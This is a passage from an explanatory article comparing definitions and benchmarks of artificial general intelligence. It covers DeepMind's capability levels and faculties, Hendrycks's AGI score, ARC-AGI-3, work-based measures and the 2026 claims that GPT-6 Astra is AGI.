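|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Crowds of online workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
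| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so evaluators would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate adults. The first version of "Levels of AGI" called Level 4 "Virtuoso".

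A system can reach a higher level on some tasks than it does overall. Morris and colleagues rated the best language models of 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple code, but as Emerging AGI overall. Their ratings were estimates based on published descriptions and on using the systems, because no standard benchmark existed. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produced better pictures than most people can draw, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users found it too hard to write good prompts.

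The levels help explain why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In the 2023 paper, the view that chatbots were already AGI corresponds to Level 1. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, corresponds to Level 2. OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, fits Level 4 better. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Legg said it was too early to declare AGI and that Astra did not seem to meet OpenAI's definition, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. If the 2023 mapping is right, OpenAI's definition is much harder to meet than Legg's, so Astra could meet Legg's definition without meeting OpenAI's.

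### Six principles

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier accounts of AGI and similar concepts, and concluded that a good definition should follow six principles:

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** A system doesn't have to think as people do or be conscious.
2. **Generality and performance.** A chatbot that can attempt almost anything but often gets it wrong has only the first.
3. **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.** Physical abilities make a system more general, but AGI doesn't require them. It does require abilities such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.
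4. **Potential, not deployment.** A system that could do a job counts even if law or custom keeps it from doing so.
5. **Ecological validity.** Tests should use realistic tasks that people value, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons.
6. **The path, not a single endpoint.** Stages help people discuss risks and policy before AGI arrives, as the levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars.

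### The separate scale of autonomy

A system's capability doesn't determine how much people let it do alone, so Morris and colleagues proposed a second scale, of autonomy, from no AI at Level 0 to full autonomy at Level 5. The last column of the table gives the level of general AI they thought would probably make each kind of use practical.

| Autonomy | Division of work | Example | General AI likely needed |
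|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | None (narrow AI is enough) |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarizing documents | Emerging |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate as equals | Training with a chess program | Competent |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and a person gives guidance | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert |
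| 5. Agent | The AI works alone | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional or Superhuman |

People can always choose less autonomy than a system could handle. A teacher might want students to write without AI, for example, however good the AI is.

The estimates in the last column look too high for some kinds of work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says current models are not general enough to be Competent AGI. Yet its examples of what AI can already do include autonomously finding and validating nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and drafting patches for them. The 2023 scheme allows for this, because a system with uneven abilities may be given more autonomy on the tasks it does best. The overall level of such a system is a poor guide to how much autonomy it can have on a particular task.

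### What the 2026 framework keeps and adds

Burnell and colleagues keep the comparison with people, the focus on capabilities, and the idea that AGI needs both breadth and strength. They drop the named levels and don't rate autonomy.

The framework's main addition is a list of what to test. In 2023, Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a general system must do, how many it must pass and whether any are compulsory. They declined to propose a benchmark because the work was complex and needed a wider range of views. The ten faculties answer the first question, and the three-stage protocol describes how to run the tests. The 2023 paper also left open whether people may use tools during the comparison. The protocol answers this only in part, because it requires the same tools for people and AI systems but lets evaluators choose which tools to allow in each test.

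"Levels of AGI" (2023) treats learning new skills and theory of mind as metacognitive abilities, while the 2026 framework makes learning a separate faculty and puts theory of mind under social cognition. A system could therefore score well in the framework's metacognition faculty and still lack the metacognitive abilities that the older scheme requires. "Levels of AGI" also lists creativity among the properties that a benchmark should measure, but creativity is not one of the framework's ten faculties.

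### Converting a profile into a level

A simple way to assign a level is to use the lowest of the ten percentiles. In their January 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues write that the lowest point of a system's capability profile determines its level. Under this rule, a system would be Competent if its lowest percentile is at least 50, Expert if it is at least 90, and Exceptional if it is at least 99.

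The invented system profiled earlier was at the 96th percentile in problem solving but only the 22nd in learning, so it is not Competent by the floor rule. But Genewein and colleagues take Competent AGI to mean the human median on most cognitive tasks, and this system is above the median in seven of the ten faculties. If "most" means more than half, and each faculty counts as one task, it is Competent AGI. It would not be if it had to reach the median on 90% of tasks. *Levels of AGI* (2023) mentions 90% only as an example of a possible rule. The paper suggests that the right figure is very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

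*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an even stricter rule for a similar set of levels. A system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and every family has to pass its own threshold. The invented system was at the 74th percentile in memory overall, but one standard deviation below average at doing postponed tasks on time. Under this rule, its memory score would drop to about the 16th percentile.

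Even if everyone agreed on a rule, the conversion would run into several problems.

**The comparison groups differ.** The 2023 percentiles refer to people with the relevant skill, and the 2026 percentiles to a broad sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. Suppose a share $s$ of that sample has a skill, and everyone who has it outscores everyone who doesn't. A system that outscores a share $p$ of the whole sample then outscores this share of the skilled people, provided that $p$ is greater than $1-s$:

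$$q=\frac{p-(1-s)}{s}$$

If 30% of the sample can program, a system at the 80th percentile of the whole sample is only at the 33rd percentile of programmers. The table shows the whole-sample percentile a system would need to reach each level.

| Share of the sample with the skill | Competent | Expert | Exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| 80% | 60 | 92 | 99.2 |
| 30% | 85 | 97 | 99.7 |
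| 5% | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.95 |

The two scales almost agree for skills that nearly every adult has, such as judging which of two sounds is louder. They differ widely for skills that fewer adults have, such as legal knowledge or programming. An evaluator would have to convert the scores task by task, and couldn't do so from the ten published percentiles. The sample would also be too small for rare skills. If 5% of people have a skill, only 50 of 1,000 adults would have it, too few to identify the top 1% of skilled adults.

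DeepMind's researchers don't always use skilled adults as the baseline. Genewein and colleagues equate AGI with Level 2 but place it at roughly the median performance of today's humans, which is an easier standard for any skill that many people lack. In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues accept either all adults or experts as a baseline, and their worked example uses both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3% of experts on a mathematics competition but in the bottom 16% of people on visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both and reached about the 68th percentile on the puzzles. By the floor rule, Gemini 3 Pro is Competent on this pair of tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't, but that conclusion combines percentiles from two different groups.

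*Levels of AGI* would count the tasks that a system passes, while a cognitive profile combines many tasks into each faculty score, so the two can rate the same system differently. Suppose each faculty has five tasks, and a system is two standard deviations above the human average on two of them and half a standard deviation below on the other three. It averages +0.5 and is above the median in all ten faculties, yet it is below the median on 60% of the tasks. A second system might be above the median on every task in nine faculties but on none in learning. It would pass 90% of the tasks, but its learning score could still be very low. The second system would probably not qualify as AGI under *Levels of AGI* either, because Morris and colleagues consider learning new skills essential.

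Burnell and colleagues list motor control under generation, but "Levels of AGI" doesn't require physical abilities. Suppose generation consists of text, speech, computer control and motor control, all weighted equally. A chatbot that scores +1 standard deviation on the first three and −3 on motor control averages zero, which puts it at the median. Without motor control it averages +1, which is at least the 84th percentile. Anyone converting a profile into a level should therefore leave motor control out, so evaluators would need to publish the motor control score separately.

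**The lowest and highest levels don't correspond to percentiles measured on a sample of people.** Level 1 is defined by comparison with an unskilled person, and the scheme has no level for an AI system that falls below it. The chatbots of 2023 might not have reached Level 1 if they had needed to match an unskilled person in all ten faculties. Llama 2, for example, could not see or hear. Level 5 requires a system to outperform every human, which no sample can establish. Outscoring all of 1,000 randomly chosen adults supports a claim to only about the 99.7th percentile. Morris and colleagues called AlphaFold superhuman because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists do, a comparison that doesn't require a sample of the public.

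With a suitable comparison group, a system's profile can support a statement such as "below Competent in learning", but it isn't enough on its own to assign an overall level.

A level also leaves out most of the profile. In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues suggest publishing a jaggedness index alongside the floor:

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the system's standard score on task $i$, capped at a limit such as three standard deviations either way, $\bar z$ is the average of these scores, and $N$ is the number of tasks. A system scores zero if it is equally good or equally bad at every task compared with people. On the two tests above, the index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers want both numbers because anyone who tracked only the floor could be surprised by the peaks. They think a system with a high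 enough floor, perhaps Competent, and peaks in the right skills could replace workers in some sectors before it reached Expert AGI. If its floor were only Emerging, large effects would be less likely, even with strong peaks.

### Realistic tasks or isolated abilities

In 2023, Morris and colleagues wanted an AGI benchmark to include open-ended and interactive tasks, which they suspected would reflect real life better than conventional AI tests or adapted human intelligence tests. They also warned that many psychological tests might not be valid for machines. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues asked for tasks that isolate each faculty. The obvious sources for such tasks are psychology experiments and conventional psychological tests.

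Each kind of task gives information that the other doesn't. If a system fails the errands test described earlier, the likely reason is poor planning, because the task requires little else. An evaluator could instead have it organize a house move, which might involve booking a van, dealing with an unresponsive landlord and handling a sofa that doesn't fit through the door. Success would be much better evidence that the system is useful, but a weakness in almost any faculty could cause a failure.

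Burnell and colleagues answer that the two approaches are complementary. Cognitive tests can explain failures and guide improvements, while trials on real work inform deployment decisions and economic forecasts. This division is sensible, but it doesn't fully answer the 2023 argument. "Levels of AGI" called for including realistic tasks in the measure of AGI itself, and these don't require deployment, since a system could organize a move in a simulation. Burnell and colleagues leave realistic work out of the profile and assign it to a separate evaluation.

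The difference matters when the two kinds of test disagree. A system might beat the median adult in all ten faculties but fail to organize the move. "Levels of AGI" (2023) would count that against it, because it holds that a system falls short of a level if it can't adequately do tasks that people typically can. Another system might organize the move well but score far below people in attention. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system behind humans in any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. The safest policy would be to require both kinds of evidence before calling a system AGI, though neither paper recommends this.

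The jaggedness paper is more open about the weakness of cognitive tests. Morris and colleagues warn that without research linking those tests to practical work, users and policymakers may not be able to tell what a score means for them. They suggest profiles of practical skills, such as writing and coding, as an alternative. A cognitive framework needs only about ten to twenty categories, but one standard list has 232 work activities and another has about 14,000 skills, so evaluators using practical skills would have to choose a few, perhaps arbitrarily.

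In an interview a few months before the framework appeared, Legg described a test that is closer to the 2023 approach. According to The Decoder, a system would first have to pass a suite of cognitive tasks that people typically do. Teams of people with full access to the system would then spend months looking for something ordinary it can't do. This search could catch a system that does well on isolated tasks but can't combine the abilities behind them. But the search would be hard to repeat in the same way for the next system, so it would be better for checking a claim of AGI than for tracking progress from year to year.

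## Other definitions and measures of AGI

Legg's search for ordinary tasks that a system can't do is one of many proposed tests of AGI. Other researchers define AGI by whether a system can match the abilities of an educated adult, learn as efficiently as people do, or do the work people get paid for. In September 2026, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive each said that AGI was here, which was true under some of these definitions and false under others.

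### Matching a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) is the closest alternative to DeepMind's framework. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and strength of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. Like DeepMind's framework, it divides cognition into ten parts, but it takes them from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which it calls the most empirically validated model of human intelligence.

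CHC theory comes from factor analysis of more than a century of human test results. Suppose scores on two memory tests correlate at 0.6, and so do scores on two tests of picturing rotated shapes, but scores on a memory test and a rotation test correlate at only 0.3. A simple explanation is that there are two broad abilities, memory and visual processing, with something in common. The full theory has narrow abilities at the bottom, such as remembering a list in order, broad abilities above them, and usually a general factor at the top. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory.

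Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 points of an "AGI score", and scored two models. The last column shows where the same abilities fall in DeepMind's framework.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Place in DeepMind's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Memory |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Perception, generation |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Reasoning, problem solving |
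| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Reasoning, problem solving, executive functions, social cognition |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Mainly executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Learning, memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Memory |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Mainly perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Perception, generation |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | None (measured across all faculties) |
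| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

"A Definition of AGI" bases a tenth of its AGI score on speed, which DeepMind's list of cognitive faculties leaves out. GPT-5 got only 3 of the 10 points for speed, so faster chips could in principle raise its AGI score by up to 7 points without improving its answers.

Metacognition has no domain of its own in the CHC-based list. The nearest entry is avoiding made-up facts, under memory retrieval, and a system could do well at that without knowing how confident to be in its answers. The list also covers little of social cognition. It includes theory of mind, as one of five abilities under on-the-spot reasoning, and recognizing facial expressions, under vision, but omits cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. A system that was very bad at working with people could therefore still score close to 100%.

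GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, a gain that took about two and a half years. Three of the ten domains did not improve at all, so extrapolating from that rate to 100% in early 2029 wouldn't be a useful forecast. A system with no long-term memory storage can't score more than 90%. As of August 2026, the project's website still listed scores for only these two models, both of which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

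The score also isn't based on a comparison with a sample of people, so it is unclear what a typical well-educated adult would get. Many university graduates would miss both the sample question on the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council. And even if a score of 100% is enough to make a system an AGI, it may not be necessary. One of the auditory tasks, for example, is keeping a beat, which some intelligent people can't do.

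Hendrycks and colleagues' list rests on factor analysis of a large body of test data, whereas Burnell and colleagues chose DeepMind's faculties by judgement. This is a good argument for the Hendrycks list, but factor analysis can find only abilities on which people differ. Nearly everyone can notice a fire alarm during a meeting or learn a simple task by watching, so these abilities explain little of the variation between people and may never appear as factors. A machine could still lack them, so their absence is a serious gap in a list of what machines need. DeepMind's wider reading of cognitive science is a reasonable way to fill it.

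The other argument is that workarounds can hide weaknesses. A system with no lasting memory can search a file of notes, so an evaluator who tests the whole system, as DeepMind proposes, may never discover that it lacks one. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and test long-term memory without external tools. DeepMind would answer that if a system reliably remembers things with the help of notes, then for anyone who uses it, it does remember them. That seems right if the notes also work in unfamiliar situations. Evaluators would have to test whether they do, and also scoring the model without tools would help them know where to look.

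Hendrycks and colleagues base their score on a list of tasks that anyone can assess by hand with the best tests available, rather than on a fixed dataset. The score therefore won't go out of date when models master one benchmark, but two assessors may arrive at different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it measures human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

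### Learning as efficiently as a person

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, objects to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks of

$$\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

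Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, experience is the practice it gets, and generalization difficulty is how much the task differs from those it has already seen. If one program masters a maze game after 50 moves and another needs five million practice rounds, they end up equally skilled, but the first is much more intelligent by this definition.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn everything people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this ability with unfamiliar games that have no instructions and require only basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object. The score accounts for the number of actions, so a system that solves a game by trying everything scores lower than one that works out the rules.

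ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. But when the test software preserved Astra's reasoning, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize now thinks leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people do.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, Astra scored 99.9% in its best setup. The test still separates the best models from many others. In October, ARC Prize listed a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 78.1% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

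The ARC-AGI-3 score measures how efficiently a player uses actions, but it leaves out money and earlier experience. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 games in the series, and even if the run had covered all of them, it would have cost $139 a game. Chollet's formula doesn't count money either, but it does count earlier experience. A model that had practised on a million similar games in training would look like a fast learner on ARC-AGI-3, because the test counts only the moves it makes in the new game.

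ARC Prize doesn't treat a full score as proof of AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while much of real life has none of these. Each ARC benchmark targets a "residual gap", something people can do and AI can't. When AI closes one gap, ARC Prize looks for another, and it is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. This approach is consistent with the definition, since a system that can acquire *any* human skill should pass each new test, though critics could call it moving the goalposts. The drawback is that these tests can rule out AGI but never confirm it.

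Chollet's best argument against a cognitive profile is that developers can raise a system's skill with training data. Two systems might both be at the 80th percentile in reasoning, one because it adapts well to new problems and the other because its developer trained it on millions of problems like those in the test. Private test items keep systems from recalling answers, but they don't reveal this difference. The second system would probably do worse on new kinds of problems.

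A defender of the profile can reply that the difference should show up in the learning faculty if evaluators score how much practice a system needs as well as its final performance. Burnell and colleagues should require this but don't. Learning efficiency still can't replace the other nine faculties. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, said that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but misses many other aspects of AGI. Astra's score, for example, doesn't show whether it can follow a conversation in a noisy room. Walsh suspects there will never be a single test for AGI, given what "general" means.

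### Doing economically valuable work

In OpenAI's charter, the term AGI refers to highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) gives the charter's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, but that wording comes from a 2023 OpenAI essay. The two definitions aren't equivalent, because a system could be smarter than most people and still be unable to do most jobs, especially if "work" includes nursing, cooking and construction. The charter doesn't specify whether it includes such jobs, or whether AI has to outperform average workers or the best ones.

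Researchers have tried to measure this kind of ability in three main ways.

**GDPval**, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At first the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. The tasks come with full instructions and require one finished product, such as a slide deck, whereas in most jobs part of the difficulty is finding out what the client wants.

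**The Remote Labor Index**, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

These first results came out within weeks of each other, and both were about economically valuable work. One suggested that AI was nearly level with professionals, and the other that it could replace almost none of them. They probably differ mostly because of the size and type of the tasks. A model might write a good memo for a law firm but fail to produce a playable game, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how much weight each kind of task should get.

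**Time horizons**, from the evaluation organization METR, avoid that choice by ordering tasks according to how long they take skilled people. METR fits a curve to a model's results:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For instance, with $h$ at 4 hours and $\beta$ at 1, a model would succeed on 73% of two-hour tasks and 12% of sixteen-hour ones. An employer who needed 95% reliability could use it only for tasks of up to about half an hour.

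METR found that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in August 2025 it estimated GPT-5's at a little over two hours. By early 2026, METR's central estimate for the best model had passed ten hours, with a very wide margin of error because it had few tasks that long. Most of the tasks involve software, so a long time horizon is better evidence that a model can complete long software tasks than that it has general ability.

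All these figures predate Astra. OpenAI published other work-related results for it, which the AGI Society collected. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI also reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. This is clear progress, but without human scores on the same tasks, the percentages don't show whether Astra outperforms people. In Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work, Astra did not reach the standard expected of an employee.

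Supporters of work-based measures can argue that these measures test what most people want to know, which is whether AI can do a job. With a cognitive profile, job performance has to be inferred from faculties, and nobody has yet shown that this can be done reliably. This is the best objection to DeepMind's framework from supporters of any rival measure, and Burnell and colleagues partly concede it by recommending trials of real work alongside the profile.

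As definitions of AGI, though, work-based measures have two problems. First, a thousand specialized programs could together outperform people at most paid work without any of them being general. Second, the work people are paid for changes as AI improves. If AI makes translation nearly free, translation becomes a smaller part of the economy, and the work that remains valuable will tend to be whatever AI does badly. AI could therefore transform the economy several times and still not outperform people at most of the work they are paid for at the time. Cognitive tests don't have this problem, because how well people can remember a list doesn't depend on how much that skill is paid.

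### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI declared the "AGI era" when it released Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said "we're into the AGI era now", but also that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but Brockman said it hadn't worked out that way.

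In the interview, Brockman suggested the criterion that a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. Brockman considers it a detail whether the system stores what it learns in the model's weights or in a file of notes. Burnell and colleagues would agree, because they judge a system by what it accomplishes. Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree, and would count Astra's reliance on notes as a reason to give it a low score.

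Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September in reply to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Crusoe built the data centre there for OpenAI. The Next Web points out that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it chips. According to Fortune (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly did, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make the claim false.

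A bigger problem is that Huang had already made an AGI claim in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. If AGI existed then, Astra can't have marked its arrival. Fortune (2026) contrasted Huang's March claim with DeepMind's framework, which had come out a few days earlier.

The AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. They include:

- Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a written conversation
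- the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something its designers can't explain
- the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen
- the employment test, in which it has to do the jobs people ordinarily do

For the imitation game, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It found evidence for Astra in several areas, including reasoning, computer use, software engineering and science, but nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed dimensions. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how little evidence supported the claims. It can't settle whether a model is AGI, because the tests conflict. Someone who considers the coffee test essential will reject any model without a body, even though an earlier model would have qualified under the imitation game alone.

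### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus had already answered Brockman on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus called Astra impressive and was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he has long recommended. But he did not accept ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Marcus later objected that Huang's post contained "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

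Marcus's own standard is a list of ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In short, an AI would have to:

1. follow a new film and explain its plot and the characters' motives
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
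5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description
7. write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
9. make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage), Brundage wins the bet if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage would give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

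On 3 September, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That judgement looks strict for at least two of them. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for part of the fourth task, although the task covers "almost any" video game and ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small sample, made up of coloured-grid games. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI also used Astra to formalize and verify the Navier–Stokes proof within days of the launch. OpenAI thus did the tenth task for one very hard proof, though the task calls for arbitrary proofs from the literature and this was a new one from OpenAI's own model.

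Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The pass mark of eight out of ten supports this objection, because only seven of the tasks are things a capable person might do in the ordinary course of a career. To pass, an AI must produce at least one work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel quality, so hardly any humans could pass. Marcus and Brundage explain that they drew the list from two essays, one with criteria for AGI and one with criteria for matching leading humans. The list works well as a bet about progress but poorly as a definition of human-level ability. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, under which a system could score 100% without writing anything good enough to be considered for a major prize.

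Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. It concludes that Astra has reached "competent" AGI, the first of four stages. But that stage only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, so a system can reach it without the autonomy across domains that the definition requires. Forrester also acknowledges that Astra loses what it learns when a session ends.

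### Which definitions count Astra as AGI

| Definition or test | Verdict on Astra | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Probably passes | Earlier GPT models already did well |
| Forrester's first stage | AGI | It builds tools and learns within a session |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not AGI | No evidence that it outperforms people at most paid work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No score, but probably below 100% | Lasting memory has to work without external notes |
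| ARC Prize | Not shown to be AGI | ARC-AGI-3 covers too little of what people can learn |
| Marcus and Brundage | Not met | It would need eight of the ten tasks |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | No verdict | No published profile, and no threshold for AGI |

The verdict under OpenAI's own definition is the most awkward for Brockman. Information Age also quoted Rebecca Johnson, who does not believe Astra has achieved AGI and thinks the hype moves much too quickly from particular tests to an "AGI era".

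A test of lasting learning would change more of these verdicts than further benchmark scores like those OpenAI published at launch, which would change few. Evaluators could give Astra and a sample of adults the same unfamiliar job for a month, with the same instructions and feedback, and compare how much each improved and how much practice each needed. The result would be relevant to Brockman's criterion, Chollet's definition and the domain in which GPT-5 scored zero. It would also provide a result for one of the ten abilities in DeepMind's profile.
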